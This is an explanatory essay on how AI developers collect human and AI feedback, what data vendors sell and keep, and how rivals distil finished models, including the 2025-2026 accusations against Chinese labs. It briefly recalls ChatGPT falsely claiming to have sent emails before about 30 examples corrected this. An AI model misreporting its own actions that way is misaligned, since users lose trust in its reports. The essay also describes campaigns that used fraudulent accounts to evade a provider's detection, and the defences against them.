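Meta used six rounds of human-feedback training for Llama 3 in 2024 and changed the labelers' task. After choosing the better answer, labelers could now improve it by editing it or telling the model what to fix. Some prompts therefore had three ranked answers: edited, chosen and rejected. Meta drew the answers from models with different strengths, including one specialised in code, and asked for harder prompts as the assistant improved. It discarded pairs of answers that were too similar. Meta trained the reward model on all the remaining comparisons but used mainly the latest batches for DPO.

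People also wrote less of the data. For many prompts, Meta generated 10 to 30 answers and used the reward model to pick one for supervised fine-tuning. Labelers wrote only 2.4% of the fine-tuning data for languages other than English. Software removed or rebalanced examples with too many emojis, exclamation marks or apologies, and models scored the rest for quality. Two of these scores often disagreed, so Meta kept examples that did well on either. Much of the quality control was now done by software, which is easier to copy than the habits of a team of reviewers.

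### Were screened labelers any better?

InstructGPT's results seem to cast doubt on the value of screening labelers. OpenAI's second group of labelers came from the same vendors but took no screening test and supplied no training data. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points), compared with 72.6% (±1.5) for the screened team.

The choice of individual labelers also made little difference to the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of labelers in the unseen group 69.6% of the time. A competitor that hired a different 40 people might therefore have built a similar reward model. However, all five groups seem to have come from the screened team, so the test doesn't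 show that OpenAI could have skipped the screening and training.

The difference in agreement is weaker evidence against screening than it looks. Suppose that in every comparison there is one answer most labelers would choose, and that each labeler independently chooses it with probability $p$. Two labelers agree if both choose it or both reject it, so their rate of agreement is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

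Agreement of 72.6% gives $p \approx 0.84$, and 77.3% gives $p \approx 0.87$, so by this rough calculation the unscreened labelers sided with the majority only slightly more often than the screened ones. The formula also doesn't account for whether the majority chose the better answer. Labelers who always picked the longer answer would agree 100% of the time but teach the model only to write at length.

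In 2019, Scale's labelers agreed with one another about Reddit summaries 46% of the time, but with the researchers only 38% of the time. The labelers may have shared an idea of a good summary that differed from the researchers', though the margins of error are wide.

Agreement also depends on how hard the comparisons are. Stiennon and colleagues found that even researchers agreed only about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs of summaries, compared with about 80% on the easiest. Agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. Labelers who notice subtle faults may agree less than careless ones because they have more to weigh. OpenAI had screened for sensitivity to such faults, which could explain the lower figure.

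People don't even agree reliably with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 10 participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called an answer much better (73.9%) than slightly better (58.6%). The sample is small, but it suggests that some disagreement between labelers comes from wavering rather than lasting differences in taste. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that labelers sometimes have no preference until someone asks for one, in which case combining more of their answers won't reveal one.

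In a test of 300 prompts for *TaP* (2025), models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, while people agreed nearly 80% of the time. Greater consistency alone doesn't justify replacing labelers with models, because models that learned from similar data may share the same mistakes.

Whether agreement is the right check depends on the labelers' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes labelers who apply the designers' judgment to new cases, those who provide evidence about something else, and those who have the authority to decide how a model should behave. Comparing labelers' answers with a researcher's suits the first role, and comparing labelers with each other can also help when the evidence concerns a fact. Neither comparison is a good test of labelers who represent a varied public, because members of that public disagree. OpenAI's screening test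 mostly treated labelers as having the first role. If the researchers had misunderstood what customers wanted, labelers who shared the misunderstanding would have passed.

A better test of labeler selection would be to train two copies of a model, one on data from screened labelers and one on data from unscreened labelers, and ask customers which they preferred. OpenAI did not report such an experiment. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that the effect of label quality on the final model can be hard to measure, and that preference data often has no correct answers to check against.

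### What could a rival write down or buy?

A rival could buy most of the labor, because OpenAI had hired through Upwork, Scale AI and Surge AI, which would also work for other customers. Schulman said that OpenAI had found some labelers who were at least as good at the tasks as its researchers, and much more careful. A company didn't need an expert for every subject either, because in his experience training a model to be helpful on non-technical questions also made it more helpful on technical ones.

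The screening tests, instructions and rules for discarding data were written down, and OpenAI and Meta published enough of them to give a competitor a good start. Schulman thought that preference data captures subtleties that would be hard to put in a manual, but he guessed that someone could distil most of them into a fairly short document with examples. On that view, someone could write down much of what labelers know about good answers by studying their choices.

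Deciding what to ask the labelers for next took tacit skill. The 30 or so examples that stopped ChatGPT from claiming to have sent emails took almost no labor to write, but someone had to notice the fault, guess that a little data would fix it, and decide what the examples should show. Dropping the question about potential harm and suspecting that the labeling screen favoured long answers took the same kind of judgment. Each solution could go into a manual afterwards, but a team could not learn from the manual how to find the next problem.

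Schulman believed this skill gave leading companies some protection from competitors. He called post-training a complex operation that needed many skilled people and a lot of "tacit knowledge and organizational knowledge". Patel told him that GPT-4 had gained about 100 points since its release on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, which means people should prefer the newer version about 64% of the time. Schulman said most of the gain came from post-training, through more and better data, more rounds of collection, and changes in what the company asked labelers to do.

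He led the team that did this work, so he had a reason to rate its skill highly, and he did not separate the effect of judgment from that of buying more data. His account does fit Meta's experience, in which progress came from many rounds of small corrections. It also fits Meta's speed, because being able to afford a new batch of comparisons every week gave the company a regular chance to learn from its mistakes.

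## What did data vendors such as Scale AI sell, and how much of the value did they keep?

OpenAI, Google and Meta bought much of their human feedback from outside companies, many of which worked for several developers at once. If the hard part of human-feedback training was getting good data from people, these data vendors may have held much of the know-how. In that case, they should have been able to charge well above the cost of labor, and their customers should have found it hard to leave.

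### What a developer buys

The most obvious service a vendor sells is finding people. Scale AI, founded in 2016, began with a large workforce of contractors who labeled text and images. It gradually enlisted better-paid people with doctorates, nursing degrees and other advanced qualifications (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). By 2025, most of Scale's revenue came from giving AI developers access to these specialists, and one annotation could cost as much as $100, according to a Reuters report carried in Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025). By contrast, a WebGPT comparison took about 10 minutes, or $5 of labor at $30 an hour.

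Vendors also sell quality control. Before founding Surge AI, Edwin Chen worked at Google, Twitter and Facebook, where vendors sent him data full of errors made by badly paid people without the right background. He called those vendors "body shops". *Feeding the machine*, a magazine feature on the industry, describes Surge's labeling platform as smaller and more selective than Scale's, with stricter checks and pay of around $30 an hour.

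Mercor, which started in 2023 as a recruiting company, puts more emphasis on software and speed. It finds and vets candidates automatically, so a developer can expand a labeling team quickly. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports the company's claim that it spends three times as much on running AI models as on salaries (presumably excluding contractors' pay). Customers often make requests with so little warning that Mercor's staff sometimes live where the customer is, according to 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese feature on data companies.

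The developer decides what its model needs to learn. A researcher told 硅星人 about a team that had divided its model into more than 20 basic abilities and 80 or 90 practical uses, and drawn them as a tree. The team added data at each point on the tree, adjusted the mixture and ran experiments to see which abilities had improved. Vendors found the experts and the tasks, but developers did the final quality checks themselves. Some developers now run ablations on the data they buy, and blacklist vendors whose data proves to be poor. A vendor can't easily run the same test, because it lacks the customer's model and the rest of the training data. Developers therefore keep most of the knowledge about which data worked.

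### From ranking answers to simulated offices

Chirag Mahapatra, a vice-president at Mercor, told 硅星人 that labelers once did jobs such as sorting spam and marking stop signs in pictures for self-driving cars. Developers then began to ask for rankings of a model's answers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Mercor later recruited mathematics olympiad medallists and people with doctorates from MIT and Harvard to write solutions and set the marking criteria.

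By 2026 a typical order had three parts: a task, a simulated workplace where a model could attempt it, and a way to score the result. In one example, a boss leaves a message asking for help with a trip to Shanghai next week "to meet someone". The model has to work out from old messages who the boss means, check the calendar for clashes and arrange the trip. The vendor has to build an email system, a calendar and a booking site that respond to the model's actions, and reset them before each new attempt. Some vendors buy the internal records of bankrupt companies to make these simulations realistic. One of them, Humanlaya, wants records only from companies that had about 100 employees at their peak.

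Scoring such a task also takes expertise. An email that the system marks as sent may have gone to the wrong person or without its attachment, so experts define a good result with a rubric, a list of separate conditions that a grader can check. Some tasks have 40 or 50 conditions, and a few have around a hundred.

Mercor has published a test of this kind of data. It had specialists prepare 1,928 tasks and trained Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on those tasks. On a separate set of 480 tasks, the model's single-attempt success rate rose from 16.11% to 27.29%, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Mercor was testing its own product, and the trained model still failed nearly three quarters of the tasks. But the test suggests that at least one vendor has learned to do some post-training itself as well as recruit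 specialists.

### How much did the vendors keep?

Mercor's finances have been reported in the most detail. The company had $614 million in revenue in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. About 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The Information, a technology news site, reported these figures from a financial document, and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarised them in Chinese. Mercor paid roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

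Contractors therefore received about $410 million in those six months, and Mercor kept about $200 million, from which it still had to pay staff and other overheads. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, cautions that the company's headline revenue is a gross figure, much of which Mercor pays out to the experts.

Mercor's 33% margin looks more like a return on resold labor than on scarce technology. It is closer to the margins of large temporary-staffing agencies such as Adecco and ManpowerGroup, which keep a little under 20% of their revenue, than to those of mature software companies, which often keep more than 70%.

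Investors expect that to change. In November 2026 Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, about 30 times its annualized gross profit in June 2026. Jai Das of Sapphire Ventures, one of the investors, said Mercor had built "something hard to replicate" (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*). Mercor has forecast a gross margin of 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030, but these are projections for investors and assume that its business will change. By 2030 it expects less than a third of its revenue to come from foundation-model companies, and most of the rest from start-ups and large firms that want to test and train models on their own work.

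Mercor's modest margin is evidence only that its skill isn't scarce enough for it to charge much more than it pays for labor. The work could still take a lot of skill, because if several vendors have the same skill, competition between them passes most of the benefit on to the developers.

Surge is the best evidence that skill at managing labelers could earn money. Its revenue was about $1.2 billion in 2024, and Chen told *Forbes* that it had been profitable almost from its first day. Scale, the older and better-known company, had revenue of $870 million that year. Surge's customers evidently thought its data was worth a price that included higher wages for labelers. Meta also found with Llama 2 that data from different vendors produced noticeably different models, which suggests that the vendors' skill mattered.

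Supplying labor to leading developers did not guarantee survival. Perrigo (2026) reports in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama, a former contractor to both companies, told creditors in November 2026 that it was winding down. Since Sama blamed lawsuits, its failure isn't clear evidence about margins.

The vendors' revenue was small compared with that of their biggest customers. Google, Scale's largest customer, spent about $150 million with it in 2024, when Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of $350 billion. OpenAI was much smaller, with 2024 revenue of about $3.7 billion according to press reports at the time, but Reuters' sources said it spent far less with Scale than Google did. If so, OpenAI's payments to Scale were well under 4% of its revenue, and Scale would have passed some of that on to contractors. OpenAI also had other vendors, so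 its total bill for human data could have been several times larger.

A vendor could keep a small share of the revenue from AI assistants and still be more profitable than the company selling them. According to the same press reports, OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024, mostly because of computing and staff costs, while Surge was making money.

None of these figures measures what preference data was worth in 2022. Much of the money in 2026 pays for expert tasks and simulated software, which developers use for training that InstructGPT didn't involve. The amounts have also grown. WebGPT's roughly 5,100 hours of labor would have cost about $150,000 at $30 an hour, and Mercor paid its contractors about 2,700 times as much in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's early purchases could have been cheap and still have greatly improved the product, because vendors can't necessarily charge as much as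 their data is worth to the buyer.

### Why customers left Scale

In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The deal inadvertently tested how much Scale's customers depended on it. Google had planned to pay Scale about $200 million that year, but within days it was planning to cut ties and had begun talks with Scale's rivals, according to a report reprinted by Ada Derana. Microsoft was also pulling back, and Elon Musk's xAI was looking to leave. The head of Handshake, another vendor, said demand had "tripled overnight".

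Reuters' sources expected Google to leave Scale quickly because of how vendors write their contracts. Google had also been spreading its work among vendors for more than a year, which made leaving easier. Still, Google could hardly have planned to move all its key contracts within days if it had relied on skills only Scale had. Customers have cut their spending on vendors at other times too, which is why Palazzolo, in *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*, calls data-labeling companies important but "not absolutely crucial".

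Five unnamed people told Reuters that Meta's competitors were worried about exposing their research priorities and plans. Customers often gave Scale proprietary data, as well as prototype products for its workers to test and label. The basic training method was no secret by then, but these companies wanted to hide from Meta which abilities they were working on and what they planned to release. Google and Microsoft declined to comment.

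OpenAI gave a different reason. A spokesperson told Metz that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of the data OpenAI needed, and that OpenAI had started winding down the work before Meta's investment. OpenAI was building models that reason at length and carry out tasks, and it wanted more expertise than Scale could provide. This account partly conflicts with what OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had said just after the deal, which was that the company meant to keep working with Scale. But *Forbes* had previously reported the wind-down, so OpenAI's departure points more to differences in vendors' skills than to fear of a leak.

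Scale did little to protect some of the material that customers gave it. *Business Insider* found in June 2025 that Scale had kept thousands of pages of project documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. They included manuals that Google had marked confidential, which explained what was wrong with its chatbot Bard and how contractors should help fix it. Noticing faults was the part of the work that instructions couldn't teach, and although the manuals wouldn't have given a competitor a new algorithm, they would have shown it which faults Google had noticed and which remedies it was trying.

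Leaks gave developers a reason to bring labeling in-house. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, told Reuters that many wanted to do this to keep their data secure, though Mercor stood to gain from recruiting the staff. Meta went unusually far by drafting its own engineers to label data. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that it was doing so a year after buying 49% of Scale, a leading vendor, and that the engineers were in open revolt. Meta had also been buying data from Mercor, so its stake in Scale evidently didn't give it all the labeling skill it needed.

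### The Mercor breach

Mercor said in a notice to the people affected that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March 2026 and downloaded data. The intruder got in through malware in LiteLLM, a free tool that connects software to AI services. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen 4 terabytes, including source code and video interviews with experts.

The hackers reportedly wanted $1 million for a copy of the stolen Mercor files and were willing to sell to more than one buyer. Kannegieter notes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day at the time. If the files contained much of the contractors' work, a competitor could have bought it for less than one day's wages. But Kannegieter adds that outsiders didn't know how much of the material was training data and how much was records about the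 experts. The low price might mean that the files contained little of value to a developer, or that buyers had no way to check what was in them.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor within days, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes the companies' training methods as the secrets at stake. OODA Loop's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* is more cautious, mentioning only unconfirmed reports that the breach had compromised customers' datasets and details of secret projects. Meta's suspension, still in force in July, is therefore better evidence of what Meta feared than of what leaked. Meta reportedly feared that the files would expose how developers run their projects, which is the kind of codified detail a vendor needs to do its job.

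Mercor's other large customers seem to have kept using it. Its revenue reached an annual rate of $2 billion in June, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still among its main customers in July. These customers may have concluded that little of importance had leaked. Or they may have had no other way to get the same experts quickly enough, which would mean that Mercor's network was harder to replace than its margins suggest.

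### Selling to competitors

A vendor can carry knowledge from one developer to another without theft. Mahapatra told 硅星人 that Mercor designs some datasets with one developer for its exclusive use, but can deliver others to several customers and spread the cost among them. Vendors have good reason to sell a dataset more than once, because a developer that buys 100,000 examples can rework them into 300,000 and won't pay for the same material again.

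The vendor's own staff also learn from each project. Foody (2026) explains in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor uses the same experts, evaluation methods and training systems for AI developers and its other business customers. "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other," he writes. He was describing how work for AI developers helps Mercor serve ordinary companies and vice versa, but the same staff could presumably also apply what they learned from one developer to a job for its competitor, even without sharing confidential files.

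The sale of training data has become a political issue because some of the buyers are Chinese. Dagher (2026) complains in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China but not sales of training data. *Forbes* reported that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labeling companies, but the figure came from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The newsletter ChinaTalk named nine American vendors in connection with such work, though the evidence differed by vendor. According to EconoTimes, data that ChinaTalk reviewed indicated that Mercor had sold Alibaba simulated environments for software engineering.

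Two people cited in The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* say Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to win more customers there, including Chinese model developers. In early December 2026, founders of two rival vendors, Micro1 and Scale, publicly attacked Mercor for selling to China. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that Mercor's head confirmed it had Chinese customers but said they brought in less than 1% of revenue, and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. At June's revenue pace, 1% would be $20 million a year. If the $500 million estimate is roughly right, nearly all of that money goes to other vendors, possibly including some of Mercor's critics.

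EconoTimes reports that one analyst firm believes Surge sold training environments to the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai, and that these played a major role in improving two of their models. The effect on the models is harder to establish than the sales, because nobody has published a version of either model trained without the environments.

*Forbes* reported that ready-made data may also reduce the time that Chinese developers spend testing different approaches to training. Vendors design their standard products around what leading developers have already found worth paying for. A competitor that buys one of these products gets the tasks and a strong hint about which kinds are useful, something the first buyers had to learn by experiment.

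## Could rivals copy the behaviour from a finished model?

A rival can avoid much of the work of managing labelers, or the expense of hiring a vendor to do it, by learning from an assistant that another company has trained. John Schulman told Patel in 2024 that a company could train on another model's outputs or use that model to compare answers. "That catches you up to a large extent," he said. He expected only smaller companies to do this, because it breaks the leading developers' terms of service and would hurt a big company's pride.

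### Learning from answers and from judgments

Both shortcuts are forms of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs or judgments of another. In the simpler one, the developer sends prompts to a stronger model, called the teacher, saves the answers, and trains its own model, the student, to imitate them. Training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\; y\sim \pi_T(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

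where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ is the student. This is the usual loss for supervised fine-tuning, except that a model wrote the answers instead of a labeler. The developer needs only the teacher's text, so it can learn from a model whose parameters and training methods are secret.

A rival that trains on a finished model's answers also benefits from decisions it never had to make. For example, a model trained on ChatGPT's corrected replies to requests to send an email would learn to say that it can't, even if its developer never knew about the problem.

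In the other shortcut, the student writes two or more answers to a prompt and the stronger model picks the best. The developer trains on those choices as it would on a labeler's, using a reward model or DPO. This trains the student on judgments of its own mistakes, which might never appear in the stronger model's answers.

### The cheap imitators of 2023

In March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released text-davinci-003, researchers at Stanford used it to make an assistant called Alpaca. They gave the OpenAI model 175 tasks written by people, and it generated 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500. They then spent less than $100 fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a base model that Meta had just released to researchers, on those examples. Five of the researchers compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written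 which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

Vicuna followed at the end of the month. Its developers, a group from Berkeley and other universities, fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. The training cost about $300. GPT-4 graded Vicuna's and ChatGPT's answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total score was more than 90% of ChatGPT's.

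Neither test checked carefully whether the answers were right. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained a series of models to imitate ChatGPT, and at first the results impressed them. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on a test of factual questions, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20% before it was trained on ChatGPT's conversations and 15% afterwards. ChatGPT scored 31%. The imitator reproduced ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its knowledge, and the crowd workers mostly hadn't noticed the difference.

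Copying a single ability worked much better. After training on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of the test, the same model scored 27%, which closed most of the gap. A rival that knows which ability it wants can apparently copy a good part of it.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a company could protect its position by training a powerful base model. They added that if two groups have equally good base models, one can easily mimic the other's behaviour without paying for expensive fine-tuning data. On that view, post-training is easier to copy than the base model, however much skill it required at first.

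*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggested that good behaviour needs little data from any source. The researchers, mostly at Meta, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on just 1,000 examples, with no preference data or reinforcement learning. They selected 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wrote the other 250 themselves. Human judges rated the model's answers at least as good as text-davinci-003's in 65% of cases and GPT-4's in 43%. Adding 30 conversations to the training data raised the share of excellent replies in longer chats from 45% to 76%.

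LIMA argued that a model learns almost all its knowledge in pre-training and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style to use. That fits GPT-4's exam scores, which human-feedback training barely changed. Fine-tuning still took skill, because although the labor was cheap, someone had to recognise a good example. Experts chose or wrote all 1,000 of LIMA's training examples, and the resulting model did better than a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on Alpaca's 52,000.

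### Using a model as the judge

Two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* (2022), which described the first well-known system for AI feedback, meaning preference judgments made by a model instead of a person. Anthropic wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers, so it replaced their judgments with a short list of written principles, which it called a constitution.

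In the first stage of the method, an assistant answered prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour, criticised each answer according to one of the principles, and rewrote it. Anthropic then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, that model wrote pairs of answers to similar prompts, and Anthropic asked a separate model, as a multiple-choice question, which answer in each pair better followed a given principle.

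The judge gives a probability for each option, so the reward model can learn how sure the judge was. If $p$ is the judge's probability for answer A and $\Delta$ is the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, the loss for one pair is

$$-\,p\,\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;(1-p)\,\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

When a labeler chooses A, $p=1$ and the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores widens. With $p=0.8$, the loss is lowest when the gap is $\log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39, so training stops pushing the scores apart there. Anthropic found that judges became overconfident when they reasoned step by step before choosing. It got better results by restricting their probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which is another written detail that a reader could copy at once.

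Anthropic used about 183,000 AI-labelled comparisons for harmlessness but still used about 135,000 human-labelled ones for helpfulness. Crowd workers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels for both, and it was also less evasive.

Google researchers tested a fuller replacement for human preferences in *RLAIF* (Lee and colleagues, 2023). They trained models on the same tasks with either human or AI preferences and asked people to compare the models' outputs.

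| Task and measure | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the fine-tuned starting model | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the fine-tuned starting model | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: answers judged harmless | 76% | 88% |

When people directly compared summaries from models trained on human feedback and on AI feedback, they preferred each about half the time. The AI judge agreed with human labelers on about 78% of summary pairs, close to the 77% agreement between labelers and researchers in OpenAI's 2020 project. Google estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

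Anthropic and Google used their own models as judges, so AI feedback isn't always a way of copying a competitor. Google got a clear improvement even with a judge no larger than the model being trained. But a newcomer without a good judge of its own could use somebody else's. UltraFeedback, the best preference dataset in the Tülu experiments, contains GPT-4's scores for four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts.

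Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used UltraFeedback to train Zephyr in October 2023. It fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a free base model, on about 200,000 conversations generated by GPT-3.5. It then applied DPO, treating the answer GPT-4 had scored highest for each prompt as preferred and a random other answer as rejected. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10, compared with 6.86 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. Meta had collected more than a million human comparisons for its model. Zephyr relied on GPT-4's scores instead, and each of its training stages took a few hours on 16 chips.

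GPT-4 also graded MT-Bench, which gave Zephyr an advantage because it had been trained on GPT-4's judgments. Zephyr was also weaker than the leading commercial models at mathematics and coding, the same pattern that Gudibande and colleagues had found. Still, by late 2023 a small team could avoid screening, instructing and checking labelers by paying for GPT-4's judgments or downloading judgments that others had paid for.

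### Copying reasoning as well as style

The finding that imitation transfers style but not ability holds less well for models that write out their reasoning. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released one such model, R1. It also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, most containing R1's reasoning. The resulting model scored 72.6% on a 2024 American mathematics contest. The same base model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning.

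Even a small set of reasoning examples from another model could help. For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned another 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on 1,000 questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and accuracy on the same contest rose from about 27% to 50%.

Reasoning probably transfers better than facts because the training examples show each step and the student model already has the knowledge needed to carry it out. Training a model on a list of facts, however confidently written, doesn't teach it facts that aren't on the list. OpenAI had hidden the full reasoning of its first reasoning model since September 2024, partly for competitive reasons, and these results explain why a competitor would want it.

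These student models learned from a teacher model that had first been trained by other means. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical, but that surpassing the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI began complaining about distillation by competitors in early 2025. A year later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic told senators and White House officials that operators linked to Alibaba had used nearly 25,000 accounts for almost 29 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.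 Anthropic reported much higher figures in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use |
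| MiniMax | 13 million | – | Coding and tool use by agents |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, in 14 days of July | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | – | 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July | Reasoning, judging of answers, cybersecurity |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000, in 20 days of March and April | Coding sessions, judging of answers |

Both shortcuts appear in these reports. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, as a reward model would. Z.ai used Claude to judge its models' outputs and to score and filter training data. Copiers could also react quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

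Such figures measure traffic, and much of it may not have become training data. In some of their exchanges, Moonshot and DeepSeek were passing their own customers' requests to Claude. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. The amounts are also small compared with what a base model needs. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges yielded 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 150 billion. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 base models on about 36 trillion tokens, roughly 240 times as many. Distillation on this scale could change how a base model behaves and reasons, but Alibaba still had to build the base model.

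Anthropic isn't a neutral source, because it sells the model it says others copied and argues that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China. It says its own research found that distillation greatly improves coding, reasoning and agents' work, even with fewer exchanges than these companies collected. But it did not measure how much any of the accused companies' models had improved.

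American agencies went further in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six developers and calls distillation the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies infer this largely from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They also list American models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and another model, V3. This is hard to reconcile with the release dates. Most of the listed models, including GPT-5, came out after R1, so they could have contributed only to later updates, and GPT-5 came out after mid-2025.

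The dispute over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has a similar gap. Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, reported that Michael Kratsios, a White House official, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful generally available model. The agencies' advisory repeated the accusation. But the only attempt to copy Fable that Anthropic describes was by Z.ai, and it failed. Anthropic also describes Moonshot passing on requests, but these went mostly to Opus, another Claude model. Researchers quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, said the accusers had shown no evidence, and some pointed to Kimi K3's own technical innovations.

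The companies said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had issued no statement by the day after the February accusations, according to *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (The Free Press Journal, 2026). Alibaba had not answered a June request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, who called the charge an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian had worked at SenseTime, which Anthropic later also accused of training on Claude's conversations.

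China's Ministry of Commerce answered more fully in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). It said the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases, presumably to suggest that Chinese developers hadn't had time to copy. MiniMax's one-day switch weakens that argument, since developers can start collecting a new model's answers as soon as it appears.

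### Making a model harder to copy

A single request for training data can look like ordinary work, so developers search for patterns across many accounts. Anthropic uses software to detect these patterns, bans groups of accounts, and requires some users to prove their identity. It also shows a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the answers less useful for training. The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends that companies share information about suspects and subtly alter the answers those suspects receive. Altered answers could do harm if a suspect turned out to be an ordinary paying customer.

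These defences seem to have some effect. Z.ai tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. It then switched to copying from an older Claude model and another American company's best model, so one company's defences mainly protected that company.

The US government has relied more on controlling computing power. The Remote Access Security Act, which would restrict foreign access to sensitive American technology through cloud services, was still in committee in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese developers' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers. China had already threatened countermeasures, according to Martindale (2026) in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

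Copying and computing power can partly replace each other. Reuters warned in *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) that distillation could undercut the chip controls by letting Chinese developers build on their rivals' abilities. Anthropic replies that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips.

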